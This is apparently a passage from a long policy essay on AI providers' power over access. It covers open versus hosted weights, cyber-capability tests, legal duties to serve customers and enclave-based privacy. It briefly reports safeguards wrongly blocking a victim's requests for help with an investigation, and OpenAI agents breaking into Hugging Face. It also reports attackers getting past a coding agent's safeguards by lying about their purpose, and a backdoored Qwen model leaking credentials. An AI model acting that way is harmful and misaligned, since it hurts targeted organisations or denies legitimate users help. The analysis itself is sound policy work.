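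The comparison becomes closer once a chatbot's memory or a firm's tuned instructions tie customers to one model, much as friend lists tied people to Facebook. Suppose a firm has 40 automated tasks and moving each one takes an engineer two days, or 80 days in all. With the 30 days' notice that Reddit gave Selig, two engineers would have about 44 working days between them and could move 22 tasks. With the 76 days that OpenAI first gave the coding tool Cursor, they could move all 40. A firm that keeps its instructions and test cases in a form that works with several models would need less time, but it would have to prepare them before receiving notice.

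Firms that sell products built on a hosted model may have more to worry about from competition with the model's provider. AI companies now make coding tools and office assistants that compete with their own customers' products. A small company that sells tax software running on OpenAI's models is only a customer today. If OpenAI launched a tax product, it would have the same reason to restrict that company as Facebook had to restrict Vine, though the company could still switch to another provider's model.

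## The conflict between preventing misuse and dispersing power

The powers that let Facebook and Reddit cut off developers also let an AI provider stop an attacker, but they affect other users too. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, safeguards on leading American models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help with its investigation. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A request to analyse an attack can look much like a request to carry one out, so a filter that blocks attackers will also block some requests from their victims.

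Each step that disperses power makes misuse somewhat harder to prevent. When several firms host the same weights, someone banned by one firm can try another. Publishing the weights weakens prevention the most. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists monitoring, filters and bans among the measures that a developer can then no longer apply to everyone. CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, points out that people who run a model themselves can also get round its built-in safeguards.

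The work of prevention then passes to whoever runs the model. Microsoft and Nvidia warn in a joint paper that organisations running open weights may have to supply their own security controls, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). Someone may have altered a copy before the organisation downloads it. The security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a version of Alibaba's Qwen, and the altered model leaked a project's credentials when triggered. Unlike a bank, a tax adviser with a downloaded model probably can't pay people to check for this.

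### The harm a release adds

Opponents of open weights often point to something harmful that a published model can do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that this is not enough, because people could already do many of those things with a search engine, older software or a hosted model. They proposed measuring marginal risk, which is the harm that an open release adds to what is possible by other means. An assessor would work through six steps:

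1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. List the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add harm despite those defences.
5. Judge how easily people could build new defences.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The team checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. It then applied the steps to two threats. It judged the marginal risk low for finding flaws in software, because hackers had long had automated tools for this, defenders could use the same models and had better access to their own systems, and the team knew of no evidence that criminals were using open models this way. It judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People could already make such images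 with Photoshop, but open models let someone with no skill make them of a particular person on a laptop.

Later evidence supports the finding on images. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

The finding on software flaws has held up less well. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). This shows that criminals use such models, but not how many of the attacks would have failed without them.

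The result of the test depends heavily on what the assessor compares a release with. Before OpenAI published its GPT OSS models in August 2025, its researchers compared them with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that they gave added harm more weight than in earlier releases because OpenAI could do little about it after publication. Comparing a release with existing open models is reasonable, but it means that a developer passes more easily once its rivals have published.

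*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) warns that each release in a series can therefore look harmless while the total risk grows. Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time, and each new model raises that rate by a tenth. The first release raises it only to 11%, but after eight releases the attack succeeds 21% of the time. An assessor could detect this growth by comparing each model with what was available on a fixed date, as well as with the previous release. The warning is somewhat more credible because Z.ai, which publishes its own models' weights, co-wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI.

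Kapoor and colleagues concede that their test is not enough to decide whether to publish a model. It leaves out the benefits of publishing and the drawbacks of not publishing, and nobody can use it to assess a danger they haven't thought of.

### What hosting has caught

The best-documented case of a provider catching attackers is an espionage campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how a group that Anthropic linked with high confidence to the Chinese state built software around the company's coding agent. The group falsely told the model that it was doing defensive security testing, and the agent then did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work against about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025, but a few of the intrusions succeeded.

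Anthropic could see the campaign only because it hosted the model. If the group had run an open model on its own servers, discovery would have depended on the victims and their security firms. But the group only had to lie about the purpose of the work to get past the safeguards, and Anthropic detected the campaign too late for some of the targets. The case is good evidence that hosting helps detect misuse, but weaker evidence that hosting prevents it.

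Ban totals are less informative because Anthropic does not say how many of the millions of accounts it closes belong to attackers. Providers could instead report how long each campaign ran before they stopped it and how many victims it had by then.

Firms that investigate break-ins could supply the missing comparison by recording whether attackers used a hosted model or their own copy, and what banned attackers did next. If most switched to an open model and carried on, hosting would be delaying harm more than preventing it. The case for hosting would be considerably stronger if most gave up or became much less effective.

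### What published models can do

British and American officials tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before the company was due to publish the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. In ExploitBench, a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. The other test is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

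The table adds results that Z.ai published in August for its next model, GLM-5.3, and for two closed models, as reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

| Model | ExploitBench score | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 24% | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 32% | 17 |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 54% (Z.ai's test) | – |
| Leading American closed models | 77% to 78% (Z.ai's test) | 28.5 |

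Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result in ExploitBench, running any code the attacker chooses on the target. The best closed models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. K3 did complete the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, so UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it initial access.

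The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending it, setting off an alarm had no consequences, and the designers had deliberately left a route through. The assessment was also preliminary, and K3's overall cyber rating is based only on ExploitBench.

Another caveat is that the testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, but criminals cannot normally buy the models in that state. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Compared with closed models as companies sell them, K3 may therefore add more to an attacker's abilities than the raw scores suggest. However, the group GTG-1002 got what it wanted from a hosted model with its safeguards on.

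Moonshot later published K3's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Within a month of the assessment, Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3, which scored much higher by Z.ai's own results. Z.ai's results for GLM-5.2 and K3 closely match the government figures, which makes the GLM-5.3 score more believable.

Open models were also catching up faster. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. The institute regards the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix their systems before anyone can download a similar model. It cautions that open models may take longer to match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

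Lower prices make the shorter lag more serious. An attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far. An attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19, though it completed fewer steps.

### Who gets the strongest models

Defenders can use this preparation time only if they get the best models first, so someone has to decide who counts as a defender. Anthropic makes that decision for Mythos Preview, which it offers only to selected organisations, such as its Project Glasswing partners, for defensive work.

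OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said it would limit the full abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In June, during the export-control dispute, the US government itself chose a few American cybersecurity firms that could use Mythos 5.

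Defensive work is a sensible criterion for access, but the company or the government still has to judge who meets it. A large bank will probably qualify. A volunteer who maintains free software used by thousands of companies also has a good claim, but has much less influence over the people who decide. A researcher who has criticised Anthropic would have to trust the company to ignore the criticism.

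Early access has produced benefits. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, writes that Mozilla's Firefox team fixed 271 bugs found by Mythos Preview in a single release. He objected to the June shutdown because it took such tools away from defenders. He argues that openness has consistently favoured defenders, who are more numerous and better coordinated than attackers. More than 80 security leaders also objected, calling the shutdown reckless.

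Judging by his own figures, defenders may need people to fix flaws more than they need models to find them. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 97. At that rate of 97 every two months, the remaining 1,499 would take more than two and a half years. The pace would probably increase, because repairs come after reports. But even at four times that pace, open models could catch up before the work was done. Admitting more organisations would help only if someone also paid for the repairs.

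Restricted access also gives the people inside the programme knowledge of weaknesses in everybody else's systems. In the worst case they could use it to seize power, as Davidson and colleagues fear. A more ordinary danger is that a few large companies get safer products and better tools months before their smaller competitors.

The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government restrictions on open models currently threaten innovation and liberty more than the models threaten security. Gomes adds that restrictions can lead people to hide their use. He cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey suggests that employees evade workplace bans, but most of them presumably wanted help with ordinary work, so it is weak evidence about whether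 restrictions would stop serious attackers.

### Delays, identity checks and filtered data

Developers can also publish a model's weights after a delay. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for about two weeks while selected security partners tested the model in controlled settings. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously justified a delay publicly on safety grounds, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

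A short delay does little harm to ordinary users, since everyone gets the weights in the end, but it also does little to help defenders. Z.ai said its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, and two weeks is long enough to warn the maintainers but not to repair that many flaws. A two-week delay also lengthens a lag of four to seven months by only about a tenth.

Tse and colleagues propose tying how a model is released to its level of risk. A developer would publish the weights of a model in the green zone. In the yellow zone, it would release the model in stages, host it, or let only approved users download it. In the red zone, it would suspend the release. The thresholds would be stricter for open models than for hosted ones, because publication gives a model to casual users and well-funded teams at once.

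Approved downloads are the weakest of these options because one dishonest or careless recipient can make the weights public. Meta tried to limit access to its first LLaMA models in 2023, but users passed the weights on. Kapoor and colleagues cite the episode as evidence that such limits are hard to enforce.

Identity checks are more useful for hosted models, because the provider can still close the account. They make it harder for a banned user to return under another name and give investigators someone to question. But a passport doesn't show what its holder intends to do, and a foreign intelligence agency can pass the checks by setting up a respectable company. The checks may deter a dissident who needs anonymity more than they deter the group behind GTG-1002.

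The tiers that Toh and Jain propose would limit this drawback, since people could still use the least capable systems anonymously. A system could also stay in a stricter tier until its developer showed that its safeguards withstood tampering.

Filtering the training data avoids the need for a gatekeeper. If developers remove dangerous material before training, the model learns much less of it, and that protection remains when people run their own copies. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has significantly reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons. One filtering method needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training, but it also discarded many harmless documents.

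An attempt at filtering on GPT OSS was ineffective, and Tse and colleagues note that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. Filtering may also suit biology better than hacking. Few people need detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but people who protect a hospital's network need much the same knowledge as people who attack it. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can separate defensive from offensive knowledge.

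Chinese developers have begun to make their models less capable of carrying out attacks. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent did this with Hy4 and Moonshot with Kimi K3.1 Pro, while Alibaba kept the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model private. China's commerce ministry had proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, and its draft could also restrict foreign use of models the ministry considers "world-leading". If the government adopts that part, people outside China could keep their copies of Kimi K3 but might not get a comparable successor.

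### When each side's conclusion follows

Whether to publish a powerful model depends mainly on how much damage misuse could do and how often gatekeepers would abuse their position. A gatekeeper is anyone who can refuse access, whether a company or a government.

| | Gatekeepers rarely abuse their powers | Gatekeepers often abuse their powers |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse does limited damage | Either choice is acceptable, so cost and convenience can decide | Publish the weights |
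| Misuse could be catastrophic | Keep the model hosted and restrict who can use it | Neither publishing nor ordinary hosting is safe |

Defenders of hosted access usually assume that misuse would be catastrophic and that gatekeepers will behave well, while advocates of open weights assume that misuse would be limited and that gatekeepers will abuse their control. Each side's conclusion follows from its assumptions, so evidence about only one assumption cannot settle the argument. Proof that K3 can break into a network would not show that governments will use their control of hosted models fairly, and the arbitrary shutdown of Fable 5 does not show that attackers would do little harm with an unrestricted copy.

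The boundary between the cells depends on numbers that nobody knows well. Publishing a model might, for example, add a 1% chance each year of an attack costing $50 billion, for an average cost of $500 million a year. If keeping the model hosted would cause $200 million a year in abuses and lost benefits, hosting is better. If the chance of the attack is only 0.3%, its average cost falls to $150 million a year and publishing is better. Current evidence on attacks isn't precise enough to distinguish 1% from 0.3%, and the harm done by gatekeepers is even harder to estimate.

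The answer can also differ between models from the same company. A model that translates letters belongs in the top row, and restricting it would achieve little. A model that can find and exploit flaws in every major browser is much closer to the bottom row, at least until people have repaired most of those flaws. Its developer might reasonably host it now and publish it in two years.

The hardest case is a catastrophic capability when the people who control access to it can't be trusted. Attackers could use the capability if it were published, but restricting it leaves those people with a dangerous capability that others lack. Where filtering works, developers could leave the capability out of the model. Otherwise someone has to hold the power to refuse access, and the danger is smaller if they can't use that power alone or in secret.

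## Legal duties proposed for AI providers

Hosted access could disperse power if the law stopped providers from cutting people off at will. The models would stay on the providers' servers, but providers would need an acceptable reason to refuse a customer and would have to defend it to someone outside the company. American law has long imposed similar duties on railways, telephone companies and electricity suppliers, mostly through common carriage, utility regulation and due process.

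### What the law asked of older networks

A common carrier must serve all lawful customers on non-discriminatory terms. The classic test is whether a business offers its service to the public without choosing among customers. In *NARUC v. FCC* (1976), a federal appeals court said that a company is not a common carrier if it decides case by case whether to deal and on what terms. A telephone company meets this test because it connects anyone who pays and does not vet the calls. OpenAI meets it only in part, because most people can buy ChatGPT Plus at the listed price, but OpenAI says in advance that it will refuse many lawful uses. A court would probably not call it a common carrier unless a legislature had done so first.

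Under utility regulation, an official body can also set prices and standards of service. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court let Illinois cap the prices of Chicago's grain warehouses because their business was "affected with a public interest". Economists use a narrower test called natural monopoly, which asks whether one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two:

*C*(*q*₁ + *q*₂) < *C*(*q*₁) + *C*(*q*₂)

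Here *C* is the cost of supplying a quantity *q*. Electricity networks pass the test because a second set of cables down every street would cost a great deal and deliver no extra power. Training a model is similar in one respect. If two companies each spend $500 million training nearly the same model, one model could serve both sets of customers for half the training cost.

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) cites scholars who consider AI models a natural monopoly, but the market shares it reports look more like rivalry. OpenAI, which once led, had 27% of spending on model APIs in late 2025, against Anthropic's 40%. The paper suggests this could be a "serial monopoly", in which each leader has market power for a few months after a major release. That is possible, but it is a weaker reason for setting prices than a lasting monopoly.

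Due process concerns how an authority reaches a decision. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh how much a person stands to lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce mistakes, and how much it would burden the government. Two years later, the Court applied this test to a dispute over electricity service. Memphis's city-owned utility had billed a family for two sets of meters and then repeatedly cut off their service. The Court held that before cutting off customers, the utility had to tell them how to dispute a bill and let them speak to an employee who could correct it.

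That right binds only governments. In 1974 the Court had ruled that a privately owned utility in Pennsylvania did not owe its customers constitutional due process, even though the state regulated it heavily. OpenAI's customers would therefore need a statute or a contract to get the protection that the Constitution gave the Memphis family.

### Protecting firms that build on a model

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, propose applying older antimonopoly rules to four layers of the AI industry: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. They worry that a company that dominates one layer will favour its own business in the next. Under a non-discrimination rule, Google could sell both models and applications but would have to treat other firms' applications like its own.

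A separation rule would instead forbid a company from owning both businesses. The Hepburn Act of 1906 did this to American railways by barring them from carrying goods for companies in which they had a stake. Narechania and Sitaraman think separation is easier to enforce because a regulator only has to check what a company owns. To prove discrimination, it has to monitor the company's conduct or wait for complaints from firms that are afraid to upset their supplier. They think the case for separation is strongest between cloud computing and the layers above it. Separating these would stop Amazon from favouring models it has invested in, but it would change little for a tax adviser who subscribes to ChatGPT.

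They also propose public options, which are services that a government runs alongside private ones. Japan, for example, was building a public supercomputer for companies working on AI. Their plan also includes a cooperative that owns a model and lets its users govern it. The cooperative is the only part of the plan that would give the adviser a vote on the acceptable use policy. A public service would give her an alternative, but only if its officials did not refuse the same people that private providers refuse.

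Ramzanali and Rajan have drafted a bill modelled on the American rule for telephone companies. It would ban "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among customers in similar situations in price, speed, reliability or access to new versions. A provider could not charge a customer for switching, reserve scarce computing power for firms it has invested in, or use confidential information from a customer's app to compete with that app. It would also have to publish its prices and its policies on refusing service.

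The bill's drafters justify this rule with the case of Windsurf, a coding tool that Anthropic cut off when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy it. They say the rule would have prohibited this. But the bill doesn't define "similarly situated", and Anthropic could argue that a firm about to join its main rival is in a different position from an independent one. If a court agreed, the rule would not cover Windsurf's case.

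The bill also would not help firms "controlled by a foreign adversary". The phrase comes from a 2024 law under which a 20% stake held by a Chinese company can be enough. Anthropic's policy generally allows a design studio in Singapore that is 40% Chinese-owned to use its models, but the bill would not protect the studio if Anthropic later refused it access.

*To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, makes the same case. Ramzanali and Wheeler report that nine in ten companies in the summer 2025 group at Y Combinator, a programme for start-ups, were built around AI, and that nearly all of them depended on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. In May 2026 they were still asking Congress and the states to legislate. The European Union's Digital Markets Act already bans similar discrimination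 by the largest platforms, but they note that the European Commission had recently decided not to extend the act to generative AI.

American regulators could act without a new statute, but the history of net neutrality suggests this would be risky. Net neutrality rules forbid internet providers to block or slow particular websites. The Federal Communications Commission adopted such rules in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025, finding that Congress had not given the commission the power to impose them. Ramzanali and Rajan think legislation is the most direct route.

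### Lawful users and government contracts

Grogan argues for a broader duty, under which a supplier embedded in critical work could not choose among lawful users, just as a power company cannot switch off a defence contractor because it disapproves of what the contractor makes. He has the government in mind as the user, but the same principle would protect a hospital or a newspaper.

The comparison with electricity is imperfect because an AI model does part of the customer's work, while a power company supplies the same current whatever its customers do. A customer who wants software for tracking protesters, for example, would be asking the provider's model to write it. The provider therefore has a better reason than a power company to refuse some tasks, though not necessarily to close the customer's whole account.

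Grogan reports that OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, limits much like those Anthropic had refused to drop in its own dispute with the Pentagon. He concludes that the danger lies in the supplier's discretion, not in any particular restriction. If so, a law could compromise by letting providers set limits as long as they stated them in advance and could not add new ones at short notice.

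The US government briefly tried to go further in its own contracts. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, published a draft clause on AI. According to Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026), the draft gave the government an irrevocable licence to use a vendor's system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing work because of the vendor's own policies.

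Companies objected, and the GSA had dropped both terms by June, as Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explains. The revised draft limited the licence to the work described in each contract. The final version took effect on 19 October. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that it still overrides vendors' commercial terms. The GSA issued the clause as a temporary departure from its regulations, and MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* says that formal rulemaking will follow.

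The final clause gives the government several protections that ordinary customers lack. Vendors must report security incidents within 72 hours and may not train models on government data without permission. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) says the clause also covers notice of model changes, moving data elsewhere and planning for the end of the contract. A very large buyer can get these terms by negotiating, but a customer such as a tax adviser would probably get them only if the law required vendors to offer them.

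Vendors also gained some procedural protections in their dealings with the government, including much of the procedure that their own customers want from them. Under the June draft, the GSA would have to give a vendor written notice, an explanation and a chance to fix a breach of its rules on unbiased AI before charging the vendor for the cost of removing its system, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that a Pentagon policy issued in October gives vendors 15 business days to answer a complaint about their models' outputs.

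### What customers can demand under existing law

The EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to explain why it has suspended an account for illegal content or a breach of its terms. The service must give the customer this explanation by the time the suspension takes effect and must say whether software made the decision. A service that also spreads its users' content to the public, such as a social network, must normally accept complaints for at least six months and may not let software alone decide them. Users can then go to an independent dispute body, but its decisions do not bind the company.

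How much of this applies to AI is less clear. The act defines hosting as storing information at a user's request. A chat app that saves conversations plausibly does that, but an API that deletes each request after answering it probably does not. Customers with zero data retention, who have the most privacy, may therefore have the weakest claim to an explanation. The complaints procedure may also not cover private chats, because they do not reach the public. The Commission can place extra duties on very large search engines, which could include ChatGPT's search feature, but those duties are mainly risk assessments and audits and don't give suspended users a way to appeal.

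The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes it easier to leave a cloud service, and it probably covers many hosted AI products. Customers have to give at most two months' notice to start a switch, and the provider then normally has 30 days to complete it while keeping the service running. From 12 January 2027 the act is due to ban switching charges. Customers can take their own data but not the provider's trade secrets, so a firm that has fine-tuned a closed model can probably take its training examples but not the resulting weights. The act does not give customers a right to stay with a provider.

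American customers depend mainly on their contracts for protection against losing access, but these often let a provider suspend an account immediately over a suspected breach. Competition law adds little protection. Under the essential-facilities doctrine, a monopolist must share something its rivals need, but only if they cannot reasonably build their own, the monopolist has refused them access, and sharing is feasible. A firm that OpenAI has cut off would struggle to meet these conditions because it can usually buy a comparable model elsewhere. Narechania and Sitaraman add that the Supreme Court has never adopted the doctrine, and that competition cases can take years and usually deal with one company at a time.

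### A firm suspended by an automated flag

Suppose a firm in Dublin sells tax software that runs on a hosted model, and 300 accountants use it. One of them uploads a client's description of a fraud, a filter wrongly flags it, and the model's provider suspends the firm's whole account. The table shows what the firm could demand under current law and under each proposal.

| Source of the duty | Notice | Reasons | Human review | Time limit | Service during an appeal |
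|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract alone | If the contract promises it | If the contract promises them | If the contract promises it | If the contract promises one | Usually none |
| Digital Services Act, if it applies | By the time of the suspension | Yes | Only if the service spreads content to the public | No fixed number of days | None |
| Narechania and Sitaraman's open access | Left to the regulator | Left to the regulator | Left to the regulator | Left to the regulator | Left to the regulator |
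| Ramzanali and Rajan's bill | Published policy only | Published policy only | No | No | None, but the firm could challenge discrimination |
| Grogan's duty to lawful users | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Yes, if its use is lawful |
| A due-process law | Before suspension, except in emergencies | Yes | Yes | For example, 24 hours | Limited service where safe |

The neutrality bill would do little for the Dublin firm, because the filter would have flagged any customer who uploaded the same document. The firm needs someone to correct a mistake quickly, and a rule against favouritism doesn't provide for that.

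A due-process law would suit this case better. The Santa Clara Principles, which civil-liberties groups and academics wrote for social networks in 2018, could serve as a model. Under the principles, companies should publish figures on their enforcement, notify each affected user, and let users appeal to someone who had no part in the first decision.

Providers can afford to have a person review every appeal, but not every ban before it takes effect. If a review takes ten minutes and a reviewer works 900 hours in half a year, reviewing all 11.4 million of Anthropic's bans in the first half of 2026 would take about 2,100 people. Reviewing only the 398,000 appeals would take about 74. A law could require human review before suspension only for accounts that other people's work depends on, because wrongly suspending those accounts does the most damage.

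Keeping the service running during an appeal is harder to justify, because some suspended customers are attackers. The provider could suspend the one accountant but not the other 299, or move the firm to an older, less capable model until someone has read the document. Either measure would have spared most of the staff affected by Belo's mistaken ban.

### Whether a duty to serve would violate free speech

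In the United States, providers could argue that laws imposing such duties violate their freedom of speech. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws in Texas and Florida that restricted how social networks could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts. But the majority said that a company expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts, and that a state may not interfere with those choices just to get what it considers a better balance of views.

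This is a serious problem for any law that would force a model to answer, because a chatbot's answers reflect its maker's choices at least as closely as a feed of other people's posts reflects the platform's. The March draft of the GSA clause avoided most of the problem because companies could decline to sell to the government, but a law that let every provider opt out could not protect every customer.

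A law against cutting off a competitor's product is easier to defend, since it regulates whom a company sells to rather than what its model outputs. Judges may also decide that some AI output has less protection. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a company expresses anything when it leaves decisions about content to an AI tool. In 2025, at an early stage of a case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

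Even a duty to give reasons could be challenged on free-speech grounds. The Texas and Florida laws required platforms to explain individual removals, and the Supreme Court told lower courts to consider whether this unduly burdened the companies' expression. Briefly explaining each business's suspension would be much less of a burden than explaining every refused prompt.

### Safety, incumbents and state control

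Critics worry that a duty to serve would stop providers from refusing dangerous requests. Ramzanali and Rajan's bill is meant to prevent this by letting providers act against malicious, fraudulent or illegal activity and respond to security incidents. Providers could also keep their filters if they applied them equally. The greater danger may be that the exception is too broad, because a company could call almost any unwelcome customer a security risk. Publishing the criteria for suspension would help if providers also had to show their evidence to an independent reviewer, in confidence where necessary. They could list the kinds of conduct that lead to suspension without revealing how their filters detect them.

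The same approach could work for restricted models. Anthropic prefers some customers to others when it gives Claude Mythos only to selected defenders, and the bill would allow this only if the preference was reasonable. A volunteer who maintains widely used software could then ask why she didn't qualify when a bank did.

Regulation can also protect incumbents. The neutrality bill sets no minimum company size, so a three-person company that hosts an open model would have the same duties as OpenAI. A threshold based on users or revenue would solve that. Firms with guaranteed access to the best models also have less reason to pay for alternatives, which is a harder problem. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that investors already avoid markets where a dominant platform might drive out a newcomer, and that similar rules for telephone networks helped internet companies grow. That history supports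 their claim about applications, but it is weaker evidence that anyone would still build rival models.

These laws could also give the state some of the control that companies lose. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the GSA's clause lets the government stop using a model at any time and test it for "unsolicited ideological content". In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, worries that officials could use that phrase to reject vendors whose content they dislike. A regulator that applied such a standard to every provider would have far more influence than an agency choosing its own software.

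Legislators could reduce this danger by limiting the duties to access and procedure, not the content of answers, and by letting customers sue providers directly so that enforcement does not depend on one agency. But duties on providers do not protect users from a government that orders a shutdown. Ramzanali and Rajan's bill explicitly allows providers to comply with the law. If the Commerce Department sent another letter like the one that took Fable 5 offline, the Dublin firm would have no claim against Anthropic and would have to challenge the American government.

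## Technical ways to limit a provider's power

A law can punish a provider for reading a customer's chats or swapping a model, but only after someone finds out. Some engineers want to build services in which the provider cannot do either. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes how Apple runs AI requests from iPhones on its servers, explains why a provider's promises are not enough. Outsiders usually cannot check a company's claim that it does not log users' text, and a server can accidentally record thousands of requests while engineers trace a fault. A provider that cannot read the text also cannot give readable chats to a court.

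However, the provider has to agree to such a design. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 defences for hosted models, 20 of which protect against the provider. Customers could use only six of those 20 without the provider's help, and the ten that rely on cryptography or special hardware all required it.

### Hardware that shuts out its operator

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose contents are meant to be unreadable even to the machine's operator. The model still works on plain text, but the text is readable only inside the enclave. Remote attestation gives the user's device evidence of what software is running there. In Apple's system, a request works roughly as follows:

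1. The phone contacts Apple through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address. It presents a single-use pass that shows the request is valid without identifying the user.
2. Apple's routing system proposes a few servers without knowing who is asking.
3. Each server supplies a signed measurement, a kind of fingerprint, of its software.
4. The phone compares the measurement with a public log of approved software, and sends nothing if they do not match.
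5. The phone encrypts the request so that only those servers can open it.
6. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns an encrypted answer and deletes the user's data.

Apple left out the remote login and general logging tools that engineers normally use. It also promised to publish every version of the software within 90 days of adding it to a log, so researchers can look for hidden recording. A bad version could therefore run for up to 90 days before outsiders could read it, but Apple could not remove it from the log unnoticed.

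Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a review by a security company, called Apple's design far better than many others. It cautioned that Apple can keep its promise to retain no user data only while it uses the system for inference, because training a model on that data would retain some of it.

Meta announced a similar service, Incognito Chat, for its AI assistant in May 2026. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) describes two outside audits of the underlying system. Trail of Bits found 28 problems, including eight severe ones that Meta fixed before launch. NCC Group spent 115 person-days auditing an earlier feature that summarises messages, and warned that users' anonymity depends on Meta not colluding with the company that runs the relay.

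Google uses its version, Private AI Compute, for features on Pixel phones such as summaries in the Recorder app, according to TechInformed's *Google launches Private AI Compute for cloud Gemini with on-device level privacy*. Outsiders can check less of it. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that the servers verify one another against Google's internal records, and that Google was still only planning to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

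In 2026 Apple began extending its Private Cloud Compute system to Google's data centres. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that for components that could leak data, the evidence must rest on hardware from at least two independent suppliers. One supplier's mistake should then not be enough to make the phone accept false evidence. Apple was still phasing in the full protections during a summer preview.

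Enclaves are popular partly because they slow models down only slightly. Zhou and colleagues report a slowdown of less than 7% for most language-model requests on Nvidia's Hopper chips, and almost none for larger models and longer texts.

The main weakness of hardware enclaves is that they can leak the data they are meant to protect. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) acknowledges that researchers have repeatedly bypassed enclave protections. Some attacks need physical access to the machine, while others exploit software faults or infer data from timing and memory use. Apple limits the damage by allowing only a few servers to decrypt each request and hiding who sent it, so an attacker who breaks into one server cannot choose whose data arrives there.

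Encrypted traffic can also reveal information before reaching an enclave. In one study that Zhou and colleagues cite, researchers used the lengths of encrypted packets to reconstruct 29% of commercial assistants' responses and infer the topic of 55%.

### Computing on encrypted data

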